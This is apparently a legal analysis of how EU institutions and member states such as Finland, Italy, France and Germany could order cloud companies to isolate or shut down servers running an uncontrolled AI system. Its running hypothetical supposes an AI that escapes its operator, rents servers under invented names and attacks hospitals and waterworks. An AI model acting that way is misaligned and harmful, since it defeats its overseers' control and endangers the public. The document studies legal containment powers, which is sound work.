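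The court confirmed that Article 29 TEU gave the Council the power to adopt the ban, the law firm Elvinger Hoss explains in *EU General Court confirms certain sanctions in the context of Ukrainian crisis*. France's media regulator could also have punished RT France for its content, but IEU Monitoring reports that the court didn't think this excluded the Council's power. The court added that a uniform ban was easier to achieve at Union level. By the same reasoning, the Council could impose sanctions on a cloud company's customer even though the company already has a cybersecurity supervisor in Ireland.

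Three Dutch internet providers brought a second challenge. Their position was closer to that of a compute provider, because they were not on the sanctions list themselves but had to block RT as members of the general category of "operators". They argued that the Council was really regulating media content rather than conducting foreign policy. The EU General Court rejected their case in March 2025, almost three years after they brought it (*A2B Connect and Others v Council*). The judges reviewed only the regulation. They had no jurisdiction over the foreign policy decision behind it, because that decision didn't name the providers.

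The RT cases may still be a narrow precedent. Baade considers the prohibition of propaganda for war the only viable justification for the ban in *EU Sanctions Against Propaganda for War*. If that is right, the cases offer less support for cutting off a customer whose activities have nothing to do with a war. But the Council's nineteenth package of sanctions against Russia, adopted in October 2025, bans the supply of certain AI and high-performance computing services to Russian customers, so sanctions can cover computing if there is a suitable target.

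### Microsoft and the Indian refinery

Sanctions can also interrupt a cloud service without a specific order to the cloud company. On 18 July 2025 the Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft stopped serving Nayara on 22 July, according to Reuters sources cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

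WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) reports that Nayara sued Microsoft in Delhi, blaming the company's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and complaining that it had lost access to its own data. Nayara meanwhile turned to Rediff, an Indian provider. Nayara's refinery was also running below capacity, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

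Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. It said it was discussing "service continuity" for Nayara with the Union, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) reports that Nayara credited the Delhi High Court's prompt intervention and said the court had closed the case in Nayara's favour.

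The episode shows that a large cloud company may cut off a customer within days of a sanctions listing, even if it isn't clear that the law requires it to. Companies have reason to be cautious, because member states must criminalise intentional breaches of EU sanctions, and the maximum fine for the most serious breaches by companies must be at least 5% of worldwide turnover or EUR 40 million. But Microsoft resumed the service while Nayara was still under sanctions. An authority that wanted an AI system to stay off therefore couldn't rely on a provider's reading of a vague ban, and would need one that explicitly covered computing.

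### Whom would the Council sanction?

Such a text might read:

> It shall be prohibited to provide computing, hosting or network services to the persons listed in the Annex, and any contract for such services shall be suspended.

This wording, which closely follows the RT ban, would bind the Irish company and cover business done in Frankfurt or Finland, regardless of who owned the servers. The difficulty is deciding whom to list in the Annex.

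Article 215(2) allows the Union to impose sanctions on people, companies, "groups or non-State entities", so no hostile state needs to be involved. The Union has long sanctioned terrorist organisations. Since 2019 it has also had a sanctions regime for those responsible for serious cyberattacks from outside the Union, including attacks that use infrastructure abroad. If a criminal group had released the AI system from another country, the Council could add the group to that regime's list without creating a new regime.

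An AI system that nobody controls is much harder to put on a sanctions list, because it isn't a person or a company. The Council might call it a "non-State entity", but anyone on the list has the right to see the reasons and challenge them in court, which a program can't do. The Council would have to list a person or company connected with the system instead.

The obvious candidate for a sanctions listing is the operator that rented the servers. Suppose it is an American AI developer whose engineers are trying to regain control of the system. A standard listing would freeze the developer's money in Europe and forbid European companies to make funds or other resources available to it. That could hinder the engineers during the emergency, unless the Council wrote in exceptions. The developer could also object that sanctions are meant to change their targets' behaviour, and that it already wants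 the system to stop. If the system had rented more servers under invented names, listing the developer wouldn't cover those accounts.

It would be even harder to present the measure as foreign policy if the developer and the victims were all in the Union. RT France was a French company too, but the Russian state financed it and the Council was responding to a Russian war. A separate provision, Article 75 TFEU, covers freezing the money of terrorists who have no foreign connection, and it requires a law adopted by Parliament and the Council. A court could infer from this that the drafters didn't intend sanctions to deal with purely internal dangers.

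Unanimity would also cause trouble. A government can abstain without blocking a foreign policy decision, but a single vote against would stop the sanctions. If the developer were a national champion, its home government might well vote no. The Council could avoid the unanimity requirement by using Article 122, as it did with the Russian assets. Before December 2025, all 27 governments had to agree every six months to renew the freeze on those assets, according to the Swedish research institute SIEPS (2025).

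### Help on request under the solidarity clause

Article 222 TFEU might support new measures because it requires the Union to "mobilise all the instruments at its disposal" when a member state suffers a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster. A 2014 Council decision defines a disaster as any situation that has or may have a severe impact on people, the environment or property. The shutdown of Germany's hospitals by an AI system would very likely qualify.

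Germany would first have to find that its own means and the Union's ordinary ones were not enough, and then ask for help. The Council would then coordinate the response through its political crisis arrangements. To get the listed servers disconnected, it could at most ask every government to use its national powers, and have the Commission share the information needed to find them.

Nobody would have much reason to challenge such a request, because it wouldn't bind any company. Article 222 also tells the Union to act jointly with the member states to protect civilians from terrorist attacks. That duty might imply the power to give the necessary orders, but the phrase "at its disposal" points to instruments the Union already has. The only new act Article 222 provides for is a decision on how to implement the clause, which the Council adopted in 2014.

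The clause could still help politically. If Germany invoked it, Ireland and Finland would have a treaty duty to assist, and either would find it awkward to leave the account running. The Council could also cite Germany's request as evidence of solidarity and urgency if it acted under Article 122 at the same time.

### A lasting power under Article 114

Article 114 allows laws that harmonise national rules so that the internal market works better. The Court of Justice has interpreted the article broadly but has set limits.

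The United Kingdom challenged the creation of ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, arguing that an agency that only gave advice didn't harmonise anything. The Court rejected this argument in 2006 in case C-217/04. It held that lawmakers could set up a body to support harmonisation, as long as its tasks were closely linked to the laws being harmonised. The judgment secures ENISA's advisory role, but that role doesn't include the power to order a cloud company to close an account.

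In two other judgments, the Court upheld powers closer to the power to give such orders. In 1994 it upheld a directive that let the Commission require member states to take temporary measures against a dangerous product. In 2014, in another case brought by the United Kingdom, it upheld an emergency power for ESMA, the Union's securities markets authority. If short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) threatens the financial system and national authorities haven't dealt with the threat adequately, ESMA may temporarily ban it, and the ban binds traders directly.

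A suspension power could copy that model:

> If a computer system poses a serious and immediate danger in more than one member state and national authorities have not contained it, the Commission may order a compute provider to isolate the system for up to 72 hours.

Supporters of a common procedure could argue that, without one, cloud companies that sell the same service in every member state would face up to 27 different shutdown laws. A common procedure would make it easier to operate across borders and spare customers in one country from the effects of another country's improvised order. The short-selling judgment also shows that an emergency order addressed to private companies can count as harmonisation.

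Opponents would cite the Court's 2000 judgment against a ban on tobacco advertising. The Court annulled that directive because Article 114 isn't a general power to regulate the market, and a law based on it must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. Opponents could argue that the real aim of a shutdown power is public security and its effect on trade is incidental. The Court has since let lawmakers pursue other aims, such as public health, if the law also improves the market. The proposal would therefore probably survive if national shutdown rules were diverging and the Commission could show how this affected cloud companies.

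The procedure is usually slow, but it can be completed in weeks. In the summer of 2020, Parliament and the Council took four weeks to exempt clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments from certain rules on genetically modified organisms. That law was short and caused little controversy. A power to switch off data centres would attract far more lobbying, and Parliament would want to debate who could use it and against whom. National parliaments normally have eight weeks to examine a draft, though the institutions can shorten this in urgent cases.

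### Could the Council act overnight?

Even five days may be too long in the running case. The Council can work faster if governments already agree. In an emergency, the High Representative can call a foreign policy meeting of the Council at less than 48 hours' notice, and the Council can vote in writing without meeting. A regulation can take effect on the day it is published in the Union's Official Journal.

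In *Skoma-Lux* (2007), the Court of Justice held that a member state can't enforce an EU regulation against people or companies before it has been published in that country's official language. An emergency order would therefore need at least English, German and Finnish versions before it could bind companies in all three countries of the running case. The Commission could prepare the text and its translations in advance, leaving an annex blank for the description of the system.

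A company that thought the regulation unlawful would normally have to obey it first and sue afterwards, because EU acts remain valid until the Union's courts annul or suspend them. RT France waited 22 days for an answer to its request for a suspension, by which time a 14-day order would have expired.

The Council's list of targets could go out of date even faster. If ministers named particular accounts in the regulation, the AI system might move to other accounts before the vote. They would do better to describe the system and let the Commission or national authorities identify its accounts hour by hour. That would give officials great power over cloud companies' customers, so the Council would have to limit it carefully, for instance by requiring technical evidence for each account and a quick way for a wrongly suspended customer to get back online.

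## How far does national security leave the decision to member states?

A member state doesn't have to wait for the Council. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), national security is the "sole responsibility" of each member state, so Finland's government can judge for itself whether a runaway AI system threatens the country. But any order it gives to a cloud company must comply with EU law. If Finnish law provides the power, Finland could probably make the company in the running case close the AI system's account within hours, and tell Ireland and the Commission afterwards. It would need evidence about this particular system and would struggle to justify stopping more of the cloud service than necessary.

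### What the treaty reserves

Article 4(2) requires the Union to respect each state's essential functions, including protecting its territory, maintaining law and order and safeguarding national security. It uses the words "sole responsibility" only for national security. The article limits the Union but doesn't give a government any power over a company. That power has to come from national law.

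Article 2(6) of NIS2 repeats this reservation, and the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act contains the same clause. Under recital 11 of that Act, the Act should not affect "matters related to national security and defence".

Because of the national security clause in NIS2, the cloud company can't argue that Irish supervision leaves Finland with no say. Finland can act under its own security laws. But if Finland's real complaint were that the company had weak passwords, it would be using those laws to do the Irish supervisor's job, and a court would probably object.

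### National security, public security or cybersecurity?

The Court of Justice (CJEU) defined national security in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), a 2020 judgment on French and Belgian rules that made telecoms companies store data about their customers' communications. The Court said that national security covers preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, particularly activities such as terrorism that directly threaten the population or the state itself. In a 2022 case about an Irish murder investigation, it refused to treat even particularly serious crime as a threat to national security.

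The treaties let states restrict free movement on grounds of public security, which is broader than national security and can include the working of essential public services. In *Campus Oil* (1984), the Court let Ireland make petrol importers buy some of their supply from a state-owned refinery, because an interruption of supplies could have endangered the country's existence. NIS2 lists national security, public security, defence and law enforcement as separate areas.

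Cybersecurity is different because the Union has legislated on it in detail to improve the internal market. Some cyberattacks threaten national security, but most don't.

An uncontrolled AI system could fall into any of these categories, depending on what it does:

- If it has only locked out its operator, the problem is one of cybersecurity, and perhaps of crime.
- If it is breaking into hospital networks, it threatens public security.
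- If it is shutting down the electricity grid or interfering with military communications, it very likely threatens national security.

A system could move from the first category to the last overnight. Finland might also argue that a very capable system threatens national security as soon as nobody controls it. The argument has some force, because the Court accepts "foreseeable" threats as well as present ones. But Finland would need solid grounds for expecting this particular system to attack, and a general fear of advanced AI would not be enough.

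Whether a threat concerns national security or ordinary crime affects how drastic the response can be. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice held that a serious threat to national security could justify storing everybody's communications data for a limited period, but that fighting crime could not. By analogy, a threat to the Finnish state might justify switching off a data centre that thousands of innocent customers use, while a series of thefts would justify only closing the thief's account.

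### Invoking security is not enough

A government can't avoid EU law just by invoking national security. In *Privacy International* (C-623/17), the British government argued that Article 4(2) put its security agencies' bulk collection of communications data beyond the reach of EU law. The Court accepted that member states define their own essential security interests and choose how to protect them, but held that a national security purpose doesn't by itself make EU law inapplicable. It repeated this in its July 2024 *Protectus* judgment, which MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* quotes.

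*Privacy International* leaves governments some room to act directly. The British rules in that case required telecoms companies to hand over the data, and the Court distinguished this from measures that a state carries out itself without imposing duties on companies, which the EU directive on communications privacy doesn't cover. A Finnish military unit that broke into the rented servers and disabled the AI system would therefore have a better claim to be outside EU law than an official who ordered the cloud company to disable it. But the distinction depends partly on the directive's wording, so it may not apply to cloud services in general.

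In *Commission v Hungary* (C-808/18), also from 2020, the Court put the burden of proof on the member state. Hungary had held asylum seekers in closed zones on its border with Serbia and argued that public order and internal security allowed it to depart from EU asylum law. The Court held that a state can't do this simply by citing its responsibilities. It must prove that the departure is necessary, and Hungary had not.

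The government may also have to reveal some of its evidence. *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) describes how Hungarian immigration authorities must follow the security agencies' opinions without seeing the classified reasons, which the person concerned can't see either. In *ZZ* (2013), the Court allowed states to limit the right to an effective remedy only as far as strictly necessary, and required them to disclose at least the essence of their grounds. A cloud company could demand the same disclosure. Finland might keep its intelligence sources secret, but it would probably have to tell the company what the AI system was doing and why closing the account would help.

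### Estonia's order to remove Huawei equipment

The pending case closest to a suspension order is *Elisa Eesti* (C-354/24), because it concerns a government that made a private company change its infrastructure. Estonia requires telecoms operators to get permission for the hardware and software in their networks. In 2022 the operator Elisa applied to use equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The authorities classified Huawei as high-risk and granted only temporary permits, so Elisa had to stop using the equipment in its 5G network by the end of 2025 and in its older networks by the end of 2029 (Covington, *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required*, 2026).

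Elisa sued, and the court in Tallinn asked the CJEU for guidance. On 19 March 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, whose advice doesn't bind the judges, proposed that member states may in principle exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a risk to national security. The judges appear not to have ruled by early December 2026.

Ćapeta rejected the argument that Article 4(2) takes the Estonian rules outside EU law. The EU's telecoms code requires secure networks, so a national rule about their security falls within the code. She treated the permit requirement as a restriction on the freedom to provide a network, one that Estonia has to justify and keep proportionate.

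Estonia must therefore specifically assess the equipment, its intended use and its risks. A "general suspicion" isn't enough, according to the CJEU's *Member States may exclude hardware and software* (2026). Covington adds that the assessment can't rest solely on geopolitical concerns. If the judges agree, Finland couldn't close an account merely because its owner used a model with a bad reputation. It would have to connect the account to an attack or a serious risk of one.

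Courts would still leave the government considerable room. MediaLaws reports that, in Ćapeta's view, EU judges can't make the complex technical and political assessment themselves. The authorities must reasonably explain why they found a genuine risk, and national courts can use special procedures to examine secret material. Estonia could also rely on non-binding EU assessments of 5G suppliers. Finland might similarly cite an evaluation of the model by the Commission's AI Office, if one existed.

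The opinion also addresses compensation. Ćapeta regards the Estonian measure as limiting how Elisa may use its property, not as depriving Elisa of it, so Elisa would normally receive compensation only if the burden was disproportionately heavy or it had too little time to adapt. An emergency shutdown would give the cloud company no time to adapt. Closing one account would cost it little, but if Finland switched off a whole site for a week, the company would have a much stronger claim than Elisa.

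The analogy has limits. Estonia was dealing with a supplier that might become dangerous over several years and gave Elisa years to replace the equipment. A runaway AI system may already be doing damage, which makes the risk easier to prove but leaves less time to assess it.

### Three exceptions in the treaties

Governments looking for a way around these limits might turn to three articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU).

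Article 72 preserves the member states' responsibility for law and order and internal security. Hungary relied on it without success. It also applies only to the part of the treaty on borders, asylum, and police and judicial cooperation, so it gives member states little defence against the rules on free movement of services.

One part of Article 346 lets a state take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only in connection with producing or trading in arms, munitions and war material. Ordinary cloud computing isn't war material, even if an army rents some of it. The other part is more useful, since it lets a state withhold information whose disclosure it considers contrary to those interests. Finland could rely on it to keep intelligence out of a notification to the Commission.

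Article 347 covers the most extreme situations, including war, a serious threat of war, and "serious internal disturbances" affecting law and order. It presupposes that a state may then take measures that disrupt the internal market. It requires the member states to consult each other on limiting the disruption, but doesn't give them a veto over the measures. If an AI system cut off electricity for days and caused widespread looting, that might meet this test, but breaking into company networks alone wouldn't.

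Governments have rarely used Article 347. Greece relied on it in 1994 to defend a trade embargo against what is now North Macedonia. The Commission took Greece directly to the Court under Article 348, which allows this when it thinks a state is abusing its powers. The judges refused to suspend the embargo, and the case ended without a final judgment after the two countries reached an agreement. The Advocate General had argued that courts could review such decisions only to a very limited extent, because security threats are hard to measure by legal standards.

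### Why Ireland's rules normally come first

Outside those extremes, the main obstacle for Finland is the home-state rule in Article 3 of the e-Commerce Directive. An online service normally must follow the rules of the member state where its provider is established, and other states may not restrict it. The cloud company's servers in Finland don't change this, because the directive doesn't treat technical equipment as an establishment in itself. American ownership doesn't change it either, as long as the company provides the service from Ireland.

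The CJEU has enforced the home-state rule strictly. In *Google Ireland* (C-376/22), decided in November 2023, Google, Meta and TikTok, all established in Ireland, challenged an Austrian law that required communication platforms to set up procedures for reporting illegal content, with fines of up to EUR 10 million. According to the CJEU's *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023), Austria could not impose "general and abstract" duties on every provider of a type of service, wherever in the Union it was based. In May 2024 the Court applied the rule against Italy, which had imposed extra obligations on online businesses such as Airbnb, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms principle of free movement of services*.

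Finland therefore couldn't require every cloud company serving Finnish customers to install an emergency off switch, or at least couldn't enforce this against companies established in Ireland. It could adopt such a rule for Finnish companies, but the rule probably wouldn't cover the largest providers.

Article 3(4) allows measures against a "given" service, which the ICLR law report contrasts with measures against a whole category. The measures must be necessary for public policy, public health, public security or consumer protection. The directive counts national security as part of public security, so it is difficult to argue that national security measures fall entirely outside it.

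The Court confirmed in June 2026 that member states can use this exception in practice. Two Czech companies had challenged French rules requiring pornographic websites to check their users' ages. According to Brandstätter's *EU states may impose age checks on foreign-based porn sites* (2026), France may apply such rules to foreign sites, but only through measures that target specific services and meet the directive's safeguards. The same judgment dealt with a French power to stop driver-assistance services from sharing the location of certain roadside checks (CJEU, *Information society services*, 2026). A Finnish law could probably work the same way, by giving an authority a general power that it then uses against one cloud company at a time.

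### May Finland close the account?

Suppose the AI system starts attacking Finnish waterworks at two in the morning. Some of the attacks come from servers in Finland that the operator rents from the cloud company. Finnish officials want the company to isolate those servers before people wake up.

Ordinarily, Finland would have to ask Ireland to act, wait until Ireland failed to act or did too little, and notify both Ireland and the Commission of its plans. Article 3(5) lets Finland skip these steps in urgent cases. It can order the company to isolate the servers at once, but must then notify Ireland and the Commission "in the shortest possible time" and explain the urgency. The directive doesn't set a limit in hours, but a notification later that morning would be safe and one sent a month later probably wouldn't be.

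The Commission then examines the measure. If it finds a breach of EU law, it can ask Finland to end the measure, but it would have to go to court to force Finland to do so.

Urgency doesn't remove the other conditions. If the company challenged the order, Finland would have to show four things:

1. The service is harming public security or presents a serious and grave risk of doing so.
2. The order is aimed at a particular service rather than at cloud companies in general.
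3. Isolating the servers will help.
4. Nothing less disruptive would work as well.

The company might contest the first point by arguing that its cloud service is working normally and that only a customer is dangerous. Finland could reply that the company is providing the computing power for the attack. This is probably enough, because the test under the directive is whether the service is causing harm, regardless of whether the provider is at fault. The company has broken no rule, which would protect it under laws that punish infringements but doesn't here.

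The third point could be harder. The system also runs in Germany, so it might continue the attack from Frankfurt after the Finnish servers stopped. Finland could answer that isolating its servers would still reduce the number of attacks, especially if Germany was preparing a similar order. That answer would be weaker if Finland knew that the system could move all its work to Frankfurt in a few minutes.

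The fourth point limits how much Finland can switch off. If the attacks come from three accounts on a site that serves 4,000 customers, Finland should isolate only those accounts. It could justify stopping the whole site only if officials couldn't tell which accounts were involved, or if the company refused to cooperate and Finland had no option but to cut the power. Even then, it should set an end date and check whether hospitals depended on the site. If the Council had declared an internal market emergency, shutting down the whole site might also break that regime's ban on certain service restrictions.

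If Finland had more time, it would first have to ask Ireland to act. Ireland has no NIS2 law, so a request for help under that directive would fail. Here the missing law would help Finland, because if Ireland replied that it had no power to act, Finland could go ahead once it had given notice of its plans.

A member state that fails to notify a restriction may be unable to enforce it. In *Airbnb Ireland* (C-390/18), the Court held in 2019 that a defendant in criminal proceedings could resist a French licensing rule because France had not notified it. The cloud company might use this judgment to contest a fine for disobeying an order, although it is less clear how the judgment applies to an urgent order that Finland notified late. The consequences may be milder under telecoms law. Ćapeta concluded in *Elisa Eesti* that a failure to notify the Commission under the telecoms code would not make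 Estonia's rules inapplicable.

Finland has two other routes. The duties to ask the home state and notify in advance don't affect court proceedings or steps in a criminal investigation, so police who seized the servers during an investigation wouldn't have to contact Dublin first. If the cloud company only rents space in the building, officials could turn to the Finnish owner, since the home-state rule probably doesn't cover colocation. But cutting the building's power would interrupt the Irish company's service, so the ordinary treaty rules on free movement would still apply. Finland would have to prove a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and show that cutting the power was proportionate.

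### Do the states hold the real power?

EU law arguably does little to restrain a determined national government. The treaties have no general state-of-emergency clause. Moberg suggests this may be because member states still regard emergencies on their territory as their own affair. A comparative report cited by Moberg found general emergency frameworks in the constitutions of 18 of the 21 countries it covered. National officials can also go to a data centre in person, while the Commission has no police force to send there.

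Court cases are also slow. Elisa's deadline for its 5G equipment fell eleven weeks before the Advocate General gave her opinion. A company that received an emergency order from Finland would have to obey or refuse long before any judge in Luxembourg considered the case.

On the opposite reading, EU law already determines much of what a government can do. A Finnish judge applies EU law directly and can suspend an order without waiting for the EU Court of Justice. Governments also seem to take the limits seriously. In February 2026 the Danish ministry responsible for emergency preparedness said that *Elisa Eesti* could affect Denmark's telecoms security law, according to MLex's *Denmark flags EU law fears over Estonian Huawei security dispute* (2026).

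EU law may have its strongest effect before an emergency. Under *Google Ireland*, Finland cannot impose general duties on Irish cloud companies, such as keeping an engineer on call or practising how to isolate an account. If Ireland doesn't impose these duties either, Finland may have the right to issue an emergency order but find that nobody at the company is ready to carry it out.

During the emergency itself, the first reading is more convincing. The urgent procedure lets a state act before anyone else approves, and few judges would order a company to reconnect a system that was attacking waterworks. The restraint comes mostly afterwards, when the government has to defend its decision and may have to pay compensation. National law can be part of that restraint. In June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the telecoms company TDC NET USD 12 million over the removal of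 Huawei equipment (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). The court found that the removal went beyond regulation. A government facing an attack on its water supply would probably accept a bill of that size, but the prospect of paying would still give it good reason to isolate three accounts rather than switch off 4,000 customers.

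## Which national laws already let a government switch off computing?

Italy and France come closest to a direct power over computing. Italy's prime minister can order the deactivation of devices in sensitive networks, and in a major cyber crisis France's prime minister can give orders to operators of vital facilities. In June 2026 the German government proposed a police power to ban the operation of any computer system that an attack comes from, which would fit the running case better than the Italian or French power. Spain, Poland, Finland and the Netherlands have emergency laws about telecoms, software flaws or scarce goods, so their governments would have to improvise. Grid companies can cut off electricity in every member state, but only for grid-related reasons, and many data centres can run on generators for days.

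| | Whom can the order address? | What must have happened? | Who decides? | What can it require? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Decree-Law 105/2019 | Users of devices in sensitive networks | A serious and imminent risk to national security | The prime minister, with a ministerial committee | Deactivation of devices or products | Probably a minor criminal penalty |
| France, Defence Code | Listed operators of vital importance | A major crisis in the security of information systems | The prime minister | Whatever measures the prime minister decides | A fine of EUR 150,000 for managers |
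| Germany, bill of June 2026 | The operator of the attacking system | A danger from a computer attack | Federal police forces | An end to the system's operation | A fine of up to EUR 500,000 |
| Poland, cybersecurity act | Whole classes of companies | A critical incident | The digital affairs minister | Duties from a list of ten | Fines |
| Spain, telecoms law | Telecoms networks and services | An exceptional threat to public order or security | The government | State management or intervention | The state can run the network itself |
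| Finland, Emergency Powers Act | Depends on the power in use | Declared emergency conditions | The government, under Parliament's control | Only what the Act lists | Criminal penalties |
| Netherlands, Goods Availability Act | Companies that make or hold goods | A risk that goods will be unavailable in an emergency | A minister | Steps to keep the goods available | Criminal penalties |

### Italy's order to deactivate devices

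Italy's Decree-Law 105/2019, *Disposizioni urgenti in materia di perimetro di sicurezza nazionale cibernetica*, protects what Italy calls its national cybersecurity perimeter. Under Article 1, the perimeter consists of public bodies and companies with a seat in Italy whose networks support an essential state function or service, where the failure, interruption or "improper use" of those networks could harm national security. The government decides who belongs to the perimeter and keeps the list confidential.

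Article 5 contains the emergency power. If the vulnerability of networks, information systems or IT services creates a serious and imminent risk to national security, the prime minister can order the total or partial deactivation of devices or products used in them. A committee of ministers responsible for security must agree. The order must be indispensable and proportionate, and can last only as long as strictly necessary to remove or reduce the specific risk. The prime minister must report it within 30 days to Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, according to a summary by the Camera dei deputati, Italy's lower house. Italy amended the decree in 2021, when it created its cybersecurity agency, but kept Article 5.

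Suppose the AI system in the running case had rented its servers in Milan. A server is plainly a device, so the power in Article 5 suits a data centre better than most telecoms laws do. It is less clear whether Article 5 covers these servers. On a narrow reading, it applies only to the networks on the list, because it is part of a law about the perimeter. A cloud company that hosts ministry records may well be on that list, but the machines it rents to an AI developer probably aren't.

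The wording also supports a broader reading. Many provisions of the decree expressly refer back to the listed networks, but Article 5 refers to networks, systems and IT services in general. It requires only that the risk be "connected" to a vulnerability, which could be in the systems under attack rather than in the cloud company's. If the servers in Milan were breaking into listed hospital networks, an Italian court would probably be reluctant to rule that the prime minister had to leave them running. The government would find it much harder to identify a vulnerability if the AI system had only escaped its operator's control.

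Italy paid less attention to what happens if a company refuses. Article 1 sets fines of up to EUR 1.8 million for eight kinds of breach, but ignoring an order under Article 5 isn't one of them. Refusal would instead fall under Article 650 of the Criminal Code, a general offence of disobeying a lawful order given for public safety, with a maximum penalty of three months' detention or a fine of EUR 206. A large cloud company would worry more about police coming to its premises than about that penalty.

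### Two weeks without TikTok

The only top-court ruling on an emergency shutdown of an online service comes from France. Riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, on 13 May 2024 over a plan to widen the local electorate. Two days later the government declared a state of emergency, and Prime Minister Gabriel Attal had TikTok blocked because rioters were using it to organise. The territory's public telecoms operator carried out the block, which lasted until 29 May.

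The French government relied on "exceptional circumstances" rather than on the state of emergency. The country's courts developed this doctrine during the First World War, and it lets the authorities go beyond their ordinary powers in extreme situations. The 1955 law on states of emergency lets the interior minister interrupt an online service that incites or glorifies terrorism, but the government didn't use that provision.

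Civil liberties groups and residents challenged the block before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Its urgent-applications judge refused on 23 May to suspend the block, finding that the applicants hadn't shown enough urgency. On 1 April 2025 the full court annulled the decision. But it also held that a prime minister may interrupt a whole social network without a specific law, on three conditions:

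1. The interruption is indispensable for dealing with particularly serious events.
2. No technical means exists of immediately taking a measure that would do less harm to people's rights.
3. The interruption lasts no longer than it takes to find and apply such a measure.

Attal's order failed because it blocked the service completely and indefinitely. The block was to last as long as the unrest continued, even if an alternative became available.

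Although the TikTok block was annulled, the ruling could help a government facing a runaway AI system. The doctrine isn't confined to telecoms, so a French prime minister could try to use it against a cloud company. Closing one account for 48 hours while engineers look for a way to filter its traffic would be more likely to meet the three conditions than the TikTok block was, and it wouldn't restrict a whole population's speech. Shutting down an entire cloud region "until the danger has passed" would repeat Attal's mistake of setting no end date.

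The government lost, but only ten months after it had lifted the block. The operator was a public body and complied, so nobody learned what would have happened if a private company had refused.

French governments also have two written powers that come closer to the running case. Both are in the Defence Code and date from 2013, although lawmakers have been revising the surrounding chapter to implement NIS2. Article L. 1332-6-4 lets the prime minister decide what measures "operators of vital importance" must take in a major crisis that threatens the security of information systems. These operators are roughly 300 companies and public bodies on a confidential list. The article doesn't limit the kinds of measure, so it could support an order to isolate a customer's servers, but only if the data-centre operator is on the list.

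Article L. 2321-2 lets state specialists act without anyone's cooperation. When a cyberattack targets systems that matter to the nation's security, economy or capacity to survive, they may enter the systems it comes from and neutralise its effects. They could disable the AI system's program. It is unclear whether they could break into a well-defended American cloud quickly enough, and asking the company would usually be faster.

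### Germany's proposed ban on operating a system

Germany's existing powers mostly concern networks. According to the text the Bundestag printed, § 16 lets the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, give orders on traffic and malware only to providers of publicly available telecoms services, which excludes cloud companies. Under § 17, the BSI can also give orders to digital service providers, but only to take security measures they have neglected.

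The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a bill that the federal government sent to parliament on 22 June, goes much further. It would give the Bundespolizei, which guards borders, railways and airports, and the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) three powers against computer attacks:

- to prohibit the operation of an IT system from which the danger comes
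- to divert, restrict or cut off the dangerous traffic
- to read, delete or change the data involved in the attack, if necessary by breaking into the system.

The first of these is effectively a suspension order. The operator need not have broken any rule, and the measures may go ahead even if they unavoidably affect third parties, such as other customers on the same machines. Under the bill, police would need a court order to secretly enter a private person's system if they can collect data there, but not to ban a system from operating. They could also order telecoms companies and digital service providers, including cloud companies, to divert or cut off traffic, and those companies would have to cooperate immediately.

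In the running example, the BKA could tell the cloud company to shut down the attacking servers in Frankfurt. The bill doesn't specify whether "system" would mean the customer's virtual machines, the physical servers underneath or the whole site. Police would have to choose the narrowest of these that would stop the attack, because German police measures must be proportionate.

The bill doesn't clearly cover an AI system that nobody controls. The danger must come from an attack "through the commission of" certain offences, including data espionage, computer fraud and computer sabotage. Those offences require intent, which an AI system cannot legally have. German police law usually requires only the outward facts of an offence and leaves guilt to the criminal courts, so judges would probably accept the order. But a company with good lawyers would raise the point, and one extra sentence in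 the bill would settle it. The power also wouldn't cover a system that was helping somebody design a pathogen, because none of the listed offences would be involved.

The Bundespolizei could use its powers only for its existing tasks, which would cover an attack on railway signals but probably not one on waterworks. The BKA would gain the task of averting dangers from attacks on IT security, along with 264 new posts.

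A company that ignored a ban would risk a fine of up to EUR 500,000, which is little for a large cloud group. But German police can generally enforce an urgent order themselves by entering the building and switching off the machines.

Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objected to other parts of the bill, which would extend the BSI's orders to companies that run internet domain names. It wants such orders to be clearly limited, proportionate and subject to court review, and to take account of what the providers already know and do. Blocking a domain name can cut malware off from its controllers, but it would do little to an AI system that is already running on rented servers and can connect to other computers by their IP addresses.

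German police can already secure servers to avert a danger, according to the bill's explanatory text. That works well if the AI system has its own racks in a colocation hall. In a large cloud, the customer's work may be spread over hundreds of machines that also serve other customers, and the cloud company can restart it elsewhere within minutes. Police who removed the hardware would harm those other customers and might not stop the AI system.

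### Poland's ten permitted duties

Poland amended its cybersecurity act on 23 January 2026 and published the amendment, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o krajowym systemie cyberbezpieczeństwa oraz niektórych innych ustaw* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026), in its official journal on 2 March. The amendment created the "protective order", which the minister for digital affairs can issue during a critical incident, the most serious class in Polish law. The order takes effect as soon as the minister announces it in the ministry's journal. Companies can't ask the minister to reconsider, but they have two months to complain to an administrative court.

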